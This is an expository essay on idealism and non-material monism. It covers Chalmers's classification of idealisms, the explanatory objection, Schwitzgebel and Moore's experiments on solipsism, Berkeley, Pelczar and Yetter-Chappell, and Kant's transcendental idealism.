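# Idealism and non-material monism about consciousness: Kant, Schrödinger and Yogacara Buddhism

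## What idealists, monists and physicalists disagree about

Idealists hold that the world depends wholly or partly on mind. Monists hold that everything is ultimately of one kind. Materialists say that kind is matter, but other monists say it is mind, or something that is neither mind nor matter. Idealism has a long history in both Europe and India. Three examples are Immanuel Kant's transcendental idealism, the consciousness-only teaching of the Yogacara school of Buddhism, and the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's view that there is only one mind.

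When two people look at the same tree from opposite sides, each has an experience of green and brown, and the two experiences differ a little because the angles differ. In each person's brain, cells fire when light from the leaves reaches the eyes. Both people would say the tree was there before they came. Idealists, monists and physicalists disagree about how the two experiences, the two brains and the tree are related.

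In this debate, consciousness means experience as it is for the one who has it, such as seeing red or feeling pain. English-speaking philosophers usually say that something is conscious if there is something it is like to be it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* gives the same formula. A camera can register a green tree and a robot could steer around it, but neither ability settles whether the green looks like anything to the camera or the robot.

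### Grounding and causing

Idealists, monists and physicalists disagree mostly about which facts hold in virtue of which others. Philosophers call this relation grounding, and it is not the same as causation. *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. On this occasion the strike consists in the picketing, but the picketing does not cause it. The causes came earlier, and might include the employer's handling of payroll deductions. The picketing is only a partial ground, because other facts must also hold, such as that the picketers work for the company. A full ground needs nothing added. *Grounding is not Causation* quotes the metaphysician Jonathan Schaffer, who says that causes link the world across time and grounds link it across levels.

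When sunlight reflects off leaves and enters an eye, cells in the visual cortex fire. A physicalist and a dualist can agree on every step in this causal chain. They disagree about whether the experience of green consists in the firing or is something further that the firing causes.

### The rival views

Physicalists believe that all concrete facts hold in virtue of physical facts. ("Concrete" excludes numbers and other abstract things, on which physicalists need not take a position.) On this view, a tree is an arrangement of particles, and so, ultimately, is each person's experience of seeing it. Critics challenge the claim about experience.

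Dualists accept the physicalist account of the tree but not of our experiences of it. They think mind and matter are fundamentally different kinds of thing, so the brain can at most cause the experience of green. They must then explain how two such different things interact.

Metaphysical idealists believe that all concrete facts hold in virtue of mental facts. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, forms this definition by replacing "physical" with "mental" in the definition of physicalism. An idealist in this sense can accept that there is a tree, but believes that its existence consists, at bottom, only in mental facts.

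Neutral monists hold that mind and matter are two arrangements of elements that are themselves neither mental nor material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutral Monism* (2005) describes the version held by the physicist Ernst Mach (1838–1916), who used colour as an example. The green of a leaf belongs to physics when we study how it depends on the source of light, and to psychology when we study how it depends on the retina, but it is the same green in both cases. Many critics have answered that a patch of colour in someone's experience is already mental, which would make neutral monism a kind of idealism. Mach, William James and Bertrand Russell replied that nothing about the patch is mental until it stands in the right relations to other elements.

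Dual-aspect monists, who usually trace their view to Spinoza, also begin from one underlying reality. But they take the mental and the physical to be two irreducible aspects of that reality, whereas neutral monists take them to be only two ways of grouping its elements. On the dual-aspect view, each person in the park could know their own brain under both aspects, by introspection and by scientific observation.

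Panpsychists hold that mentality is fundamental and exists throughout nature. They need not believe that a tree has a mind, because it is enough that its smallest parts have some extremely basic kind of experience. A panpsychist is an idealist only if they also hold that those parts have no fundamental properties except mental ones. Someone who thinks that electrons have experience, and that their positions in space are a further, non-mental fact, is a panpsychist but not an idealist.

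### Chalmers's classification of idealism

Idealists disagree about what happens to the tree when both people leave the park. For an anti-realist idealist, a tree's existence consists in its appearing that there is a tree, or in closely related appearances. Because hallucinated trees also appear, the anti-realist usually counts only appearances that cohere with others. The anti-realist must also explain how a real tree can exist when nobody is looking at it. John Stuart Mill appealed to the experiences people would have if they went to look, while George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century bishop who is the standard example of an idealist, appealed to the mind of God.

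Realist idealism is the view that the physical world exists independently of our observations but is mental in nature. A tree is still there when nobody is looking at it, and physics may describe its structure correctly. On this view, physics doesn't settle what has that structure. The realist idealist's answer is experience, though not the experience of the people who see the tree. Chalmers argues that the familiar objections to idealism mostly apply to the anti-realist kind. He thinks the most important of these is the explanatory objection, that anti-realist idealism leaves the order and agreement of experiences unexplained.

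Anti-realists typically start from worries about knowledge and are reluctant to assume that anything exists beyond appearances. Realists tend to start from the problem of fitting consciousness into nature, and will accept a large hypothesis if it makes sense of the whole.

Chalmers also distinguishes idealists who think every experience needs a subject, someone who has it, from those who do not. Experience without subjects is a familiar idea in Buddhism, which denies that there is a self. Chalmers is not sure he can make sense of the idea, but he thinks it is worth taking seriously. Denying subjects does not remove every difficulty about separate minds, because experiences still come in bundles. A person on the north side of a tree does not have the view from the south, and someone who denies that there are subjects must still explain why.

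His remaining distinction concerns the minds that do the grounding:

- Micro-idealists ground everything in the mentality of fundamental particles, or whatever the smallest physical things turn out to be. They have to explain how a multitude of tiny experiences could add up to one person's view of a tree, which philosophers call the combination problem. They also have to find relations between separate minds that could do the work of distance in space.
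- Macro-idealists rely on minds such as those of humans and perhaps other animals. Too much goes on where there are none. It is hard to see how the position of a particle far from any conscious life could consist in facts about human experience.
- Cosmic idealists rely on a single mind, that of the universe or of a god. Distances are less of a problem here, since they could be relations within one field of experience. The hard part is to say how one mind could constitute two people, each of whom lacks the other's experience.

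Chalmers finds the cosmic version of idealism the most promising, though he considers every position on mind and body implausible. He thinks idealism is not much less plausible than its main competitors.

Chalmers places Leibniz near micro-idealism and Berkeley, at least before God comes in, near macro-idealism. He describes Yogacara as tending towards cosmic idealism, though he concedes that he treats historical material only superficially. His placement of Yogacara is open to doubt, because classical Yogacara authors explain experience through many separate streams of mind. Martin Korth, in *Two comments on Chalmers classification of idealism*, objects to sorting idealists by size at all. He argues that traditional idealists wanted to account for things such as goodness and numbers, which are not located in space, and that they took space itself to arise from something non-spatial. This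 objection counts against applying the scheme to Kant, for whom space belongs to our way of perceiving and cannot measure what lies behind it, but it doesn't undermine the scheme's intended use, which is to compare answers to the mind-body problem.

### How many philosophers accept idealism

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, ran its latest survey of professional philosophers in October and November 2020. Of the 7,685 people it approached, 1,785 completed it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 6.63% of those who answered the question about the external world accepted or leaned towards idealism, 5.44% skepticism and 79.54% non-skeptical realism. On the question about the mind, 51.93% chose physicalism and 32.08% non-physicalism.

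Chalmers, who worked on the 2009 survey, has admitted a fault in the first question, which allows for a realist who is a sceptic but not for a realist who is an idealist. In that survey 4.3% accepted idealism, and Chalmers doubts that better wording would have raised the figure much. PhilPapers (2020) reused the question, so a realist idealist still had to choose between two answers that both fit, or tick more than one. The share accepting idealism was higher in 2020, but this is poor evidence of a revival because that survey covered a broader population.

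The figures also do not show what the non-physicalists believe instead. On a separate question about consciousness, 21.96% favoured dualism and 7.55% panpsychism, but neither idealism nor neutral monism was an option. The organisers also left out questions from non-Western traditions, and outside six English-speaking countries they approached only philosophers who publish in English. The results are therefore weak evidence of how specialists in Buddhist thought regard idealism.

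### What exists and what can be known

The claim that the tree consists of experience is about what exists, while the claim that the two people can know the tree only as it appears to them is about knowledge. Someone can accept the claim about knowledge without taking a position on whether the tree, apart from them, is matter, mind or something for which nobody has a concept.

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) set out transcendental idealism in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787) and defended it against an early reviewer in the *Prolegomena* (1783). He held that the objects we experience in space and time are appearances, and that we can have no knowledge of things in themselves, meaning what exists independently of our way of experiencing. He used "appearance" to mean an object in space or time as we can experience it, not an illusion.

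Chalmers does not count Kant as a metaphysical idealist, since Kant is an idealist at most about the part of reality that we can know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism*, appearances exist at least partly in virtue of our experience of them, while things in themselves do not. Metaphysical idealism requires that every concrete fact hold in virtue of mental facts, and Kant could not assert that of things in themselves without claiming knowledge he says we lack. His readers have never agreed on how far even appearances are mental. Among the philosophers who answered a question about him in 2020, 45.43% leaned towards "one world", on which appearances and things in themselves are the same things considered in two ways, and 34.90% towards "two worlds", on which they are different objects.

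*Idealist implications of contemporary science* (2023) defines idealism more widely, as a family of views that share three principles: we meet the world only through representations, the structure of the human mind extensively shapes how the world appears, and no mind-independent world of objects matches, even in broad outline, what physics and mathematics describe. These principles don't require everything to be mental, and the paper counts both Kant and Yogacara as idealist.

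Yogacara was one of the two most influential schools of Mahayana Buddhism in India. Asanga and Vasubandhu, two brothers who lived around the fourth to fifth century, systematized it, Asanga in the *Mahāyānasaṃgraha* and Vasubandhu in the *Twenty Verses* and *Thirty Verses*. They held that what seem to be external objects are only contents of cognition, a thesis called mere representation (*vijñapti-mātra*). Scholars still argue over whether the thesis concerns what exists or what can be known.

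Erwin Schrödinger (1887–1961), the Austrian physicist who won a Nobel Prize for his part in creating quantum mechanics, wrote on philosophy throughout his career. His main philosophical texts are *Mind and Matter* (1958) and *My View of the World*, which joins two essays he wrote thirty-five years apart (The Marginalian, 2026). In *My View of the World*, he holds that there is only one consciousness, of which all of us are different aspects. He took this idea from Vedanta, the Hindu tradition that builds on the Upanishads. He granted that no logical argument could establish it, and said the same of the belief in an external world that acts on the mind. In *Mind and Matter*, he writes that "the world is given to me only once", and not once as existing and again as perceived (quoted in The Marginalian, 2022). The doctrine did not come from his physics. *Remarks on Schrödinger's Concept of Consciousness*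 points out that he wrote the earlier essay in 1925, shortly before he discovered wave mechanics, and that his views changed little over the following decades.

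## The objection that a mind would have to produce a consistent universe

Kant, the Yogacara authors and Schrödinger all have to answer the same objection. If the world depends on mind, then some mind would seem to have to produce it and keep it consistent for everyone who looks. This is a form of the explanatory objection, and its steps are:

1. Our experiences are orderly, and different people's experiences fit together.
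2. Order on this scale is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so something must explain it.
3. Physicalists and dualists can explain it by physical things that exist whether or not anyone perceives them, and that act on everyone's senses.
4. Idealists deny that such things exist apart from mind, so they need a mind to do the same work.
5. No human mind could do it. Nobody knows enough, and nobody can arrange the world by willing it.
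6. Idealists must therefore leave the order unexplained or bring in a far greater mind, for which there is no other evidence.

The argument is that idealism explains the order less well because it leaves more to chance, not that idealism contradicts itself. An idealist who can explain the order equally well has therefore answered it. Idealists respond in different ways. John Stuart Mill and his followers doubt that the order needs a source outside possible experience. Berkeley accepts the greater mind in the last step and thinks nature is full of evidence for it. Realist idealists reject step 4 because they think a mental world can exist independently of us without a mind that designs or runs it.

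### Four facts about experience

The order in our experience includes at least four facts:

- Experience is regular over time. Water that someone puts in the freezer in the evening is ice in the morning.
- Observers agree. When lightning strikes a tree, everyone nearby sees the same tree catch fire.
- Things resist our will. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Moore, in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, published in 2015, describe an attempt to draw the queen of clubs from a deck by sheer resolve. The card was the ten of diamonds.
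- Things seem to go on existing when nobody perceives them. Bertrand Russell's example was a cat that goes out of sight and comes back hungry. If the cat did not exist in the meantime, it is odd that its appetite kept growing.

Some of these facts can hold without the others. Dreams resist our will, but they are irregular and nobody shares them. Two players in a video game can agree about what is in a room even though the game draws the room only when one of them enters. But the computer must store a description of the room, and an idealist has to say what corresponds to that description in the real world.

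Chalmers uses the example of a table, which looks one way to him now and related ways from another angle or when he comes back tomorrow. Seen face-on, a one-metre edge takes up about 28 degrees of a person's field of view from two metres away and about 14 degrees from four metres. From a corner, the rectangular top looks like a lopsided diamond. Anyone who knows the table's size and shape and the position of their own eyes can predict each of these views. They can also predict what a friend across the room will see, and what both of them will see tomorrow if nobody moves the table.

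A single table would explain why thousands of views of it fit together, because a few measurements of the table determine them all. If only the views exist, it is not yet clear why they fit together. Michael Pelczar (2019), in *Defending Phenomenalism*, recalls Leibniz's comparison of our experiences to drawings of one landscape from different places. The natural explanation for why such drawings match is that there was a landscape.

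### Three meanings of "a mind produces the world"

The objection's talk of a mind that produces the world can mean three different things.

It may mean that a person's own mind causes the world, as it presumably causes their dreams. Step 5 of the objection counts against this idea, but hardly any idealist holds it.

The claim that a mind produces the universe may mean that a greater mind causes our experiences. Berkeley's God is the standard example, and the contemporary idealist Bernardo Kastrup also relies on a single mind larger than any of ours.

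Or it may mean that experience constitutes the world without causing it. If a table consists in experiences as the truck drivers' strike consists in their picketing, no mind has to produce it. But this doesn't explain why the experiences that make up the table fit together, just as knowing that the strike consists in the picketing doesn't explain why all the picketers came to the same gate on the same morning.

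### Experiments on whether only one's own mind exists

Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists. Schwitzgebel and Moore treat it as a scientific hypothesis and test its predictions, although philosophers often assume that no evidence could count against it, since any evidence would be one more experience. They consider the version in which nothing exists except one person's stream of conscious experience, not even an unconscious part of that person's mind.

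Eric Schwitzgebel was the only subject, and he did all three experiments in one day. He allowed himself to assume that he could reason, knew what he was experiencing, and could remember what had happened since the experiments began, but not that there had been a yesterday.

The failed card draw doesn't refute solipsism, because a solipsist doesn't have to claim to control their experiences. People who close their eyes see shifting colours that they can't predict or control, and a solipsist can say that all experience is like this. Schwitzgebel and Moore therefore looked for signs of something that could reason or remember better than Schwitzgebel's conscious mind.

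In the first experiment, a spreadsheet generated 20 four-digit numbers, none of them divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Schwitzgebel took about two seconds to guess whether each was prime. He then used the spreadsheet to test them, and checked everything by hand. His checks confirmed 11 of his guesses and 19 of the spreadsheet's results. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time (p = .008). When he repeated the test with Roman numerals, his checks confirmed 13 of his guesses and 19 of the spreadsheet's results (p = .044). He later traced both of the spreadsheet's apparent errors to his own slips, one in long division and one in converting a Roman numeral.

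A solipsist could propose a law of experience by which seeing a numeral leads directly to seeing the word "prime" beside it. The law would have to separate primes such as 1867 and 3023 from non-primes such as 1387, which can't be told apart by how they look. It would therefore have to depend on a mathematical property that was not in Schwitzgebel's consciousness when the word appeared.

The second experiment tested memory. Alan Moore, then Schwitzgebel's graduate student, read out 20 three-digit numbers and, in a separate test, 20 groups of three letters. Schwitzgebel recalled seven of the numbers and eight of the letter groups. Moore then showed him what he said were the same lists and explained that the numbers came from the decimal expansion of 1/2012 and the letter groups from every other letter of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech.

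Schwitzgebel confirmed by hand that both lists followed these rules. The items he remembered also fitted them, so the forgotten items had very probably been on the original lists, preserved by something other than his memory. He and Moore put the odds that some simple rule would match seven remembered items by luck at about one in a million, even allowing for a billion possible rules. This overestimates the odds, because they used about a million for the number of ways to choose 7 items from 20. The correct number is 77,520, which makes the odds about one in 13 million.

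In the third experiment the two men played 20 games of speed chess. Moore won 17 and one ended in stalemate. Schwitzgebel could see afterwards that many of the moves against him were good, but he could not have thought of them himself.

These experiments do not disprove solipsism, because a solipsist can still appeal to laws that jump across gaps in time or depend on meanings the person is unaware of. They are good evidence that something exists outside one's own conscious mind, but as Schwitzgebel and Moore acknowledge, it could be material, divine, or Schwitzgebel's own unconscious mind. The experiments therefore do not help us choose between a physical table and an idea in the mind of God.

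### God as the source of order

In *Idealism Without God*, Helen Yetter-Chappell identifies two roles that God plays in Berkeley's philosophy. He makes it true that a tree still exists when no human or animal perceives it, and he accounts for the regularity of our perceptions. Scholars disagree about how he does the first. He may perceive the tree all the time, or he may perceive it and also intend that we should see it if we were in the right place. Or he may not perceive it continually, but ensure that anyone who looked would have the right experience.

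The differences matter because God presumably understands every possible tree, not just the actual ones. If being in God's mind were enough for a tree to exist, every possible tree would exist. The reading in which God also has intentions avoids this problem, because he intends us to see only some of the trees he can conceive.

Berkeley explains all four facts by appeal to God. Experience is regular because God's will is constant, and observers agree because one God gives ideas to everyone. Things resist us because his will is not ours, and the tree continues to exist when we do not attend to it because he still does. Berkeley also thought his opponents were worse off, because they could not explain colours, sounds or tastes by the laws of motion.

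On Berkeley's view, God's mind must contain all the detail of the physical world that it replaces. Chalmers points out that even if a cosmic mind grounds the world, we can reasonably ask what explains the order among its appearances. A follower of Berkeley can reply that God wants an orderly world, and that a purpose is a better place to end an explanation than a bare law. But nobody could work out from God's goodness that a one-metre edge takes up 28 degrees of the visual field at two metres. To get that figure, Berkeley's follower has to add that God keeps to the laws of optics, and then all the predictions come from those laws.

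Leibniz (1646–1716) relied on God in a different way. He held that reality consists of monads, simple mind-like substances that never act on one another. Each monad has its own series of perceptions, and God created them all so that the series match, as two well-made clocks keep the same time without being connected. Leibniz called this pre-established harmony. It explains how two people can agree about a table even though no table acts on either of them.

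All the order then comes from the act of creation. With only a thousand monads, 499,500 pairs of histories must agree. God would not have to compare them pair by pair if he worked from a single plan of the world. But the plan would then explain the agreement in much the same way as a physical table would, which leaves the question of why there should be a plan in a mind and not simply a world.

Brentyn Ramm, in *Panpsychism and the First-Person Perspective*, tries to keep something like Leibniz's many perspectives without God. He draws on Douglas Harding, a twentieth-century mystic and philosopher who described reality as a network of observers that, unlike monads, affect one another. On this view, a thing is all of its appearances to other observers. The same being appears as a person from a few metres away, as cells from very close up, and as a planet from the Moon. Everything corresponds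 to at least one conscious perspective, so nothing depends on whether a human is looking. Veridical perceptions differ from hallucinations only in degree, because more observers share them and they cohere better.

This explains agreement only if the observers affect one another in a lawful way, and the laws would still need a basis. Ramm also concedes that distance is a difficulty, because observers in the network are not located in a space that exists independently of them. He suggests that the distance between two observers is how far apart they appear to others, but he does not offer a full account of space on this basis.

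### Possible experiences without God

Phenomenalism is the view that physical things consist in actual or possible experiences. PhilPapers traces it to two chapters of Mill's 1865 book on the philosopher William Hamilton. Mill called physical things "permanent possibilities of sensation". Each possibility can be stated in the form "if someone were at this place at this time, they would have this experience", which philosophers call a sensation conditional. On this view, to say that there is a rock on an unvisited part of Mars is to say that anyone who went there would have experiences of a rock.

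This accounts for unperceived things, since a conditional can be true when nobody is looking. It also allows for resistance to our will, because wishing does not change what we would see. Regularity and agreement between observers are harder to explain. Phenomenalists must say why the conditional about what a person would experience from the north side of the table is consistent with the one about what a person would experience from the south side.

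Phenomenalists cannot say that the conditionals fit together because there is a table, since on their view the table consists in those same conditionals. Each conditional is therefore a basic fact, and Chalmers objects that this leaves an enormous number of basic facts that match one another for no reason. He rejects the theory for the same reason we usually prefer simple theories to complicated ones. Yetter-Chappell similarly objects, in *Idealism and the Best of All (Subjectively Indistinguishable) Possible Worlds*, that someone who keeps the dispositions that Berkeley's God sustained, but removes God, has nothing left to explain them.

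Chalmers's objection applies to phenomenalists who believe that possible experiences ground everything. A more cautious phenomenalist could say that they ground only physical facts, and that something non-physical, such as God or an unknowable reality, lies behind them and causes our experiences. This explains the order in our experiences, but Chalmers thinks the position is unstable. Once idealists admit that something causes all our experiences of tables, they may be tempted to say that this thing is what tables really are.

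Schwitzgebel and Moore are more sympathetic to Mill about everyday patterns. When we see a ball and reach for it, we feel something round. A law connecting sight directly to touch might be enough to explain this, without a real ball that causes both experiences. They think a whole new kind of thing, beyond experience, is a lot to assume just to explain one such pattern. Chalmers's objection is more persuasive when we consider many patterns together, since a real table would explain the view from every angle, the feel of the wood, and what another person sees.

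Pelczar defends an updated version of Mill's view that rests on three claims:

- Conscious experience does not reduce to anything more basic.
- Any possible world exactly like ours in its mental features, including its potentials for experience, has all the physical features that ours has.
- These potentials are pure, which means that nothing further grounds them and that only other potentials for experience could explain them.

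On this account, a gold brick is a potential for experiences of a gold brick that cohere with all other potential experiences. Dreams of a gold brick don't cohere in this way, so the potential to have them isn't enough to make the brick exist.

Pelczar thinks the theory has an advantage over its rivals. Many people feel that a world physically identical to ours could have contained no consciousness, but they also want mind and matter to be one kind of thing. Physicalists who reduce mind to matter must reject the first view, and so must idealists who think that apples consist of actual experiences. Pelczar can accept it, because all the potentials could exist even if nobody ever had an experience.

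Pelczar replied to the explanatory objection in an earlier book, from 2015. According to Chalmers, Pelczar argued that all sensation conditionals are basic, but that a relatively small group of them can explain the rest. This group consists of the conditionals that make up the laws of nature and those that describe the starting conditions to which the laws apply. The conditionals about tomorrow's view of the table would then follow from this group rather than being separate coincidences.

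Chalmers answers that the smaller group is still immensely complex, because it has to ensure that the laws of physics seem true wherever anyone might look. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is short because it mentions only masses and distances. It would no longer be short if we replaced "mass" with a list of all the experiences that anyone could have with scales, pendulums and telescopes. Pelczar can still use the word "mass", but only as an abbreviation for that list. He concedes that complexity is a disadvantage of his view, but thinks that theories with a separate domain behind experience have worse problems. He and Chalmers mainly disagree here about whether those problems are worse.

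### Yetter-Chappell's world of experience without God

In her book *The view from everywhere* (2025), Yetter-Chappell, a realist idealist, argues that something outside us must sustain unperceived objects and account for the regularity of our perceptions, but that it need not be a god. She starts from the reading of Berkeley on which God keeps a tree in existence by perceiving it. She notes that only God's sensory experiences are needed for this, so his goodness, beliefs and intentions can be removed. That leaves a vast unity of experience, which she compares to a tapestry.

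The tapestry contains experiences of every object from every possible perspective. A daffodil in it is yellow from an ordinary human perspective, purple from the perspective of someone with inverted colours, and striped with ultraviolet from a bee's perspective. Yetter-Chappell ties each colour to a perspective, so the flower is never both yellow and purple all over from the same perspective. The relations that unify one person's experience also unify the tapestry, including the relation that joins the yellow to the trumpet shape and the spatial relation that puts the flower above its stem. Laws like those of physics govern how the tapestry changes.

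This answer also accounts for the four facts. The daffodil's colours are actual experiences, not merely possible ones, and they exist even when nobody is in the garden. When two people look at the flower, their minds literally overlap with it, and they agree because each person's experience includes part of the same daffodil. The tapestry does not depend on them, so they cannot change it at will, and its laws keep it regular.

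But the laws may be far more complicated than those of physics. When lightning strikes a tree, the tree catches fire from the perspective of a human, a Martian and everyone else. If each perspective needed its own law, there would be a vast number of laws, and something would have to keep them consistent. Yetter-Chappell regards this as a real worry and insists that this consistency cannot be a "brute miracle".

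She suggests two replies. The first is that laws for a single thread might be enough, because perhaps the unity of experience works like a tapestry, in which lifting one thread lifts the threads around it. For example, someone who sees a line drawn across the blue of a blue circle also sees a divided circle, and no second line is needed to divide the shape. The second is that there are many laws, one for each thread, and further laws that coordinate them. She finds this less elegant, and accepts that both replies need more work.

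The blue circle is an easy case, since the colour and the shape fill the same part of one view. A scratch on the north side of a table changes the view from the north but not from the south, while a fire changes both. The relations that unify the tapestry must determine which changes appear from which perspectives, so they must include the geometry of a solid table. Yetter-Chappell has not yet shown how they could do so without a separate rule for each perspective.

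In Yetter-Chappell's later paper, the microscopic parts of the tapestry give rise to the larger ones through additional laws, much as dualists think brains give rise to experiences. But her theory needs these laws even for perspectives that nobody occupies, while dualists need them only where there are brains. According to *Helen interviewed on Idealism* (2021), she had only about 30% confidence in idealism while she was writing the book.

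### Physicalism's own unexplained laws

Idealists can reply that physicalists also stop at something unexplained. Physicalists can explain why water freezes by the way its molecules interact, and explain those interactions by deeper laws, but they have no explanation for the deepest laws. Schwitzgebel and Moore similarly argue, on the solipsist's behalf, that unexplained patterns in experience do not by themselves force us to believe in something behind experience, just as unexplained laws and random events in the material world would not force us to believe in immaterial things behind it.

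The reply is correct that every theory has basic facts and is no worse for having some. But theories can differ greatly in how many independent facts they take as basic. Suppose a person could look at a table from a thousand places in a room, at any minute of one day. That makes 1.44 million possible views, and a phenomenalist who treats each one as basic has that many basic facts about one table. A physicalist needs the table's shape and position, the lighting and the laws of optics, along with an account of how brains and experiences are related.

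Unlike a list of separate views, the physicalist's list also lets us work out the view from a place that nobody has yet considered. If views are truly separate, we can't infer the next one even from a thousand others.

This comparison is sometimes unfair to idealists. Laws alone do not put a table in a room, so physicalists also have to take the starting arrangement of the universe as given, and that may be extremely complicated. But they state the arrangement once, whereas the phenomenalist has to restate it for every possible observer. Calling the agreement between observers a coincidence can also mislead. If ten people each name one of ten shapes at random, the chance that all ten agree is one in a billion, but this figure assumes that nothing connects their answers. Pelczar can say that laws connect people's experiences, though he then has to show that these laws are reasonably simple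 when they mention only experience.

A simpler hypothesis also need not contain fewer things. Russell thought that the external world was a simpler hypothesis than solipsism, but Schwitzgebel and Moore object that such a world contains billions of people and vastly more objects. Yetter-Chappell doubts that a theory is worse just because it includes twice as many electrons. A large world with a few laws can still leave fewer matches between experiences unexplained than a small collection of experiences that happen to fit together.

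The explanatory objection is therefore strong against a phenomenalist who treats each possible experience as basic. It is much weaker against realist idealists, who can explain the order in experience by a single shared world, as physicalists do. These idealists still have to show that their laws are as simple as those of physics, and Yetter-Chappell's account is weakest on this point. Physicalists who want to reject every form of idealism need a further argument.

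### The test for Kant, Yogacara and Schrödinger

We can use the four facts to test the three positions, because each position makes some of the facts easier to explain and others harder.

Kant denied that he was repeating Berkeley, and he did not rely on God to keep unperceived objects in existence. Because he held that space and time belong to our way of perceiving, he had to explain why different people perceive the same table in the same place, and why the table follows laws that none of them chose.

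Agreement between observers is the most obvious difficulty for the Yogacara philosophers, who held that there are many streams of mind but no external objects to connect them. They must also explain what connects yesterday's experience of a table with today's if no table lasted through the night.

Schrödinger held that there is only one mind, which makes it less surprising that two people's experiences of a table match. It is harder for him to explain why that mind cannot draw the queen of clubs whenever it wants to, why its experiences follow the laws of physics, and what happens to the table when nobody is in the room.

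## Kant on appearances and things in themselves

Kant thought that we supply the form of what we experience but not its matter. When someone sees and smells a red rose, the redness and the scent are sensations, which they have only because something affects their senses. They can't produce these sensations at will or work out in advance what they will be like. The rose also has a shape, stands to the left of another rose, and opens over several days. These are spatial and temporal features, and Kant held that space and time are the forms in which human beings receive whatever affects them.

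In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant separates form from matter by subtraction. He starts with the idea of a body and removes everything we think about it through concepts, such as that it is a substance or exerts a force. He then removes what comes from sensation, such as its hardness and colour, which leaves its extension and shape. He concludes that space and time are the forms of sensibility, our capacity to receive sensations. He later called this view formal idealism for that reason, and in *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783, translated 2004) he proposed the name "critical idealism" so that readers would stop confusing it with Berkeley's idealism.

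### The argument about space

Kant's main argument is in the Transcendental Aesthetic, the part of the *Critique* that deals with the senses. It depends on two technical terms. A representation is a priori if we do not get it from experience. An intuition is an immediate representation of a single thing, such as the sight of this rose, whereas a concept, such as "rose", applies to many things. The argument runs roughly as follows:

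1. To perceive things as outside me, or as beside one another, I must already represent space. I can't have acquired that representation by perceiving such things.
2. I can think of space with nothing in it, but I can't represent there being no space.
3. Our representation of space is therefore a priori.
4. There is only one space, and what we call different spaces are parts that we mark off within it. Roses, by contrast, are instances of the concept "rose" and not parts of it.
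5. We represent space as containing infinitely many parts, and no concept contains infinitely many representations within itself.
6. Our representation of space is therefore an intuition.
7. Geometry consists of necessary truths that nobody can derive from the definitions of their terms.
8. Only an a priori intuition could provide such truths, because experience shows only what has held so far.
9. Nobody can intuit the features of an independent thing in advance of the thing itself.
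10. Space is therefore not a feature of things in themselves or a relation between them. It is only the form in which outer things appear to us.

Kant illustrates the point about geometry with a triangle. A philosopher can analyse the concepts of a straight line, an angle and the number three for as long as he likes without discovering what the angles of a triangle add up to. A geometer extends one side and, from the corner where the extension begins, draws a line parallel to the opposite side. Angles equal to the triangle's three angles now lie side by side along a straight line, so they add up to two right angles. The geometer had to draw the figure, at least in imagination, but the result holds for every triangle.

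Later mathematics and physics have weakened this part of Kant's argument more than any other. Nineteenth-century mathematicians constructed consistent geometries in which the angles of a triangle add up to more or less than two right angles, and Einstein used one of them to describe gravity. It now seems that we have to measure the objects around us to find out which geometry fits them. How much this harms Kant's case depends on how much it relies on geometry. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant*, P. F. Strawson took the argument from geometry to be the central one, while Henry Allison relies more on the points about how we represent space, which don't require Euclid to be right about the physical world.

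Kant also uses mirror images to argue that space is not a feature of things in themselves. A right hand and its mirror image agree in every length and angle, but the image is a left hand, and no glove fits both. Kant thought that no description of either hand by itself could capture this difference, which depends on how each hand relates to space as a whole. He also thought that the parts of a thing in itself could not depend on a whole in this way. Someone who believes that space exists independently of us can accept his account of the hands and reject only this last assumption.

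### The neglected alternative

Even if Kant is right that space is the form of our intuition, space could also be a feature of things in themselves. Someone who can never take off green glasses sees every leaf as green, but the leaves may be green anyway. Hermann Pistorius raised a version of this objection in the 1780s, and Adolf Trendelenburg made it famous in the nineteenth century. Philosophers call it the neglected alternative because Kant seems to have considered that space comes from us or that it belongs to things in themselves, but not that both might be true.

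One reply appears in the *Critique of Pure Reason* itself. If a triangle were a thing in itself, Kant asks, how could we know that it must obey conditions that lie in us? Any match between our form of intuition and independent things would be a coincidence, and geometry would lose its certainty about objects. But this argument shows only that we could not know that things in themselves are in space, whereas Kant makes the stronger claim that they are not.

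Recent defenders therefore appeal to the nature of intuition, an approach for which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Lucy Allais and Marcus Willaschek. An intuition presents its object, whereas a description can be composed in advance and turn out to be true of something we have never met. So if we have an intuition of space before any independent thing affects us, what it presents cannot be a feature of such a thing. Kant makes a related point in the *Prolegomena*, where he says he can attach no sense to the claim that our representation of space resembles things in themselves, just as he can attach none to the claim that the sensation of red resembles whatever causes it in cinnabar, a red mineral.

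If this reply succeeds, it shows that space as we intuit it belongs only to appearances. Things in themselves could still have some other order that corresponds to the spatial one, as a map reference corresponds to a place without resembling it. Some scholars have attributed such a view to Kant. It would help him with the explanatory objection, because this other order could account for the order in what we perceive. But he could not claim to know that it exists.

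Kant had a second, indirect argument. He thought that if the world in space and time were a thing in itself, we could prove both that it has limits and that it has none. The contradiction disappears if the world is an appearance, because then it does not exist as a completed whole that must be either finite or infinite. Even if both proofs are sound, this argument is about the world in space and time and does not directly show that space itself comes from us.

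### Two senses of "outside me"

A rose three metres away is outside me in what Kant calls the empirical sense, meaning that it is somewhere else in space. Something is outside me in what he calls the transcendental sense only if its existence does not depend, even partly, on my representing it. The rose does not meet this condition, because it is an appearance. A thing in itself does meet it, but is not outside me in the empirical sense, because it is not in space. A memory of the rose is outside me in neither sense.

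Kant is both an empirical realist and a transcendental idealist. As an empirical realist, he holds that roses exist in space and that we perceive them directly, and as a transcendental idealist, he holds that space and everything in it are appearances. He thought his opponents were the ones who had trouble explaining how we know that bodies exist. If bodies are things in themselves, we are immediately aware only of our own ideas and must infer that bodies cause them. Descartes saw that this inference might fail. Kant avoids it only by changing what it takes for a body to exist.

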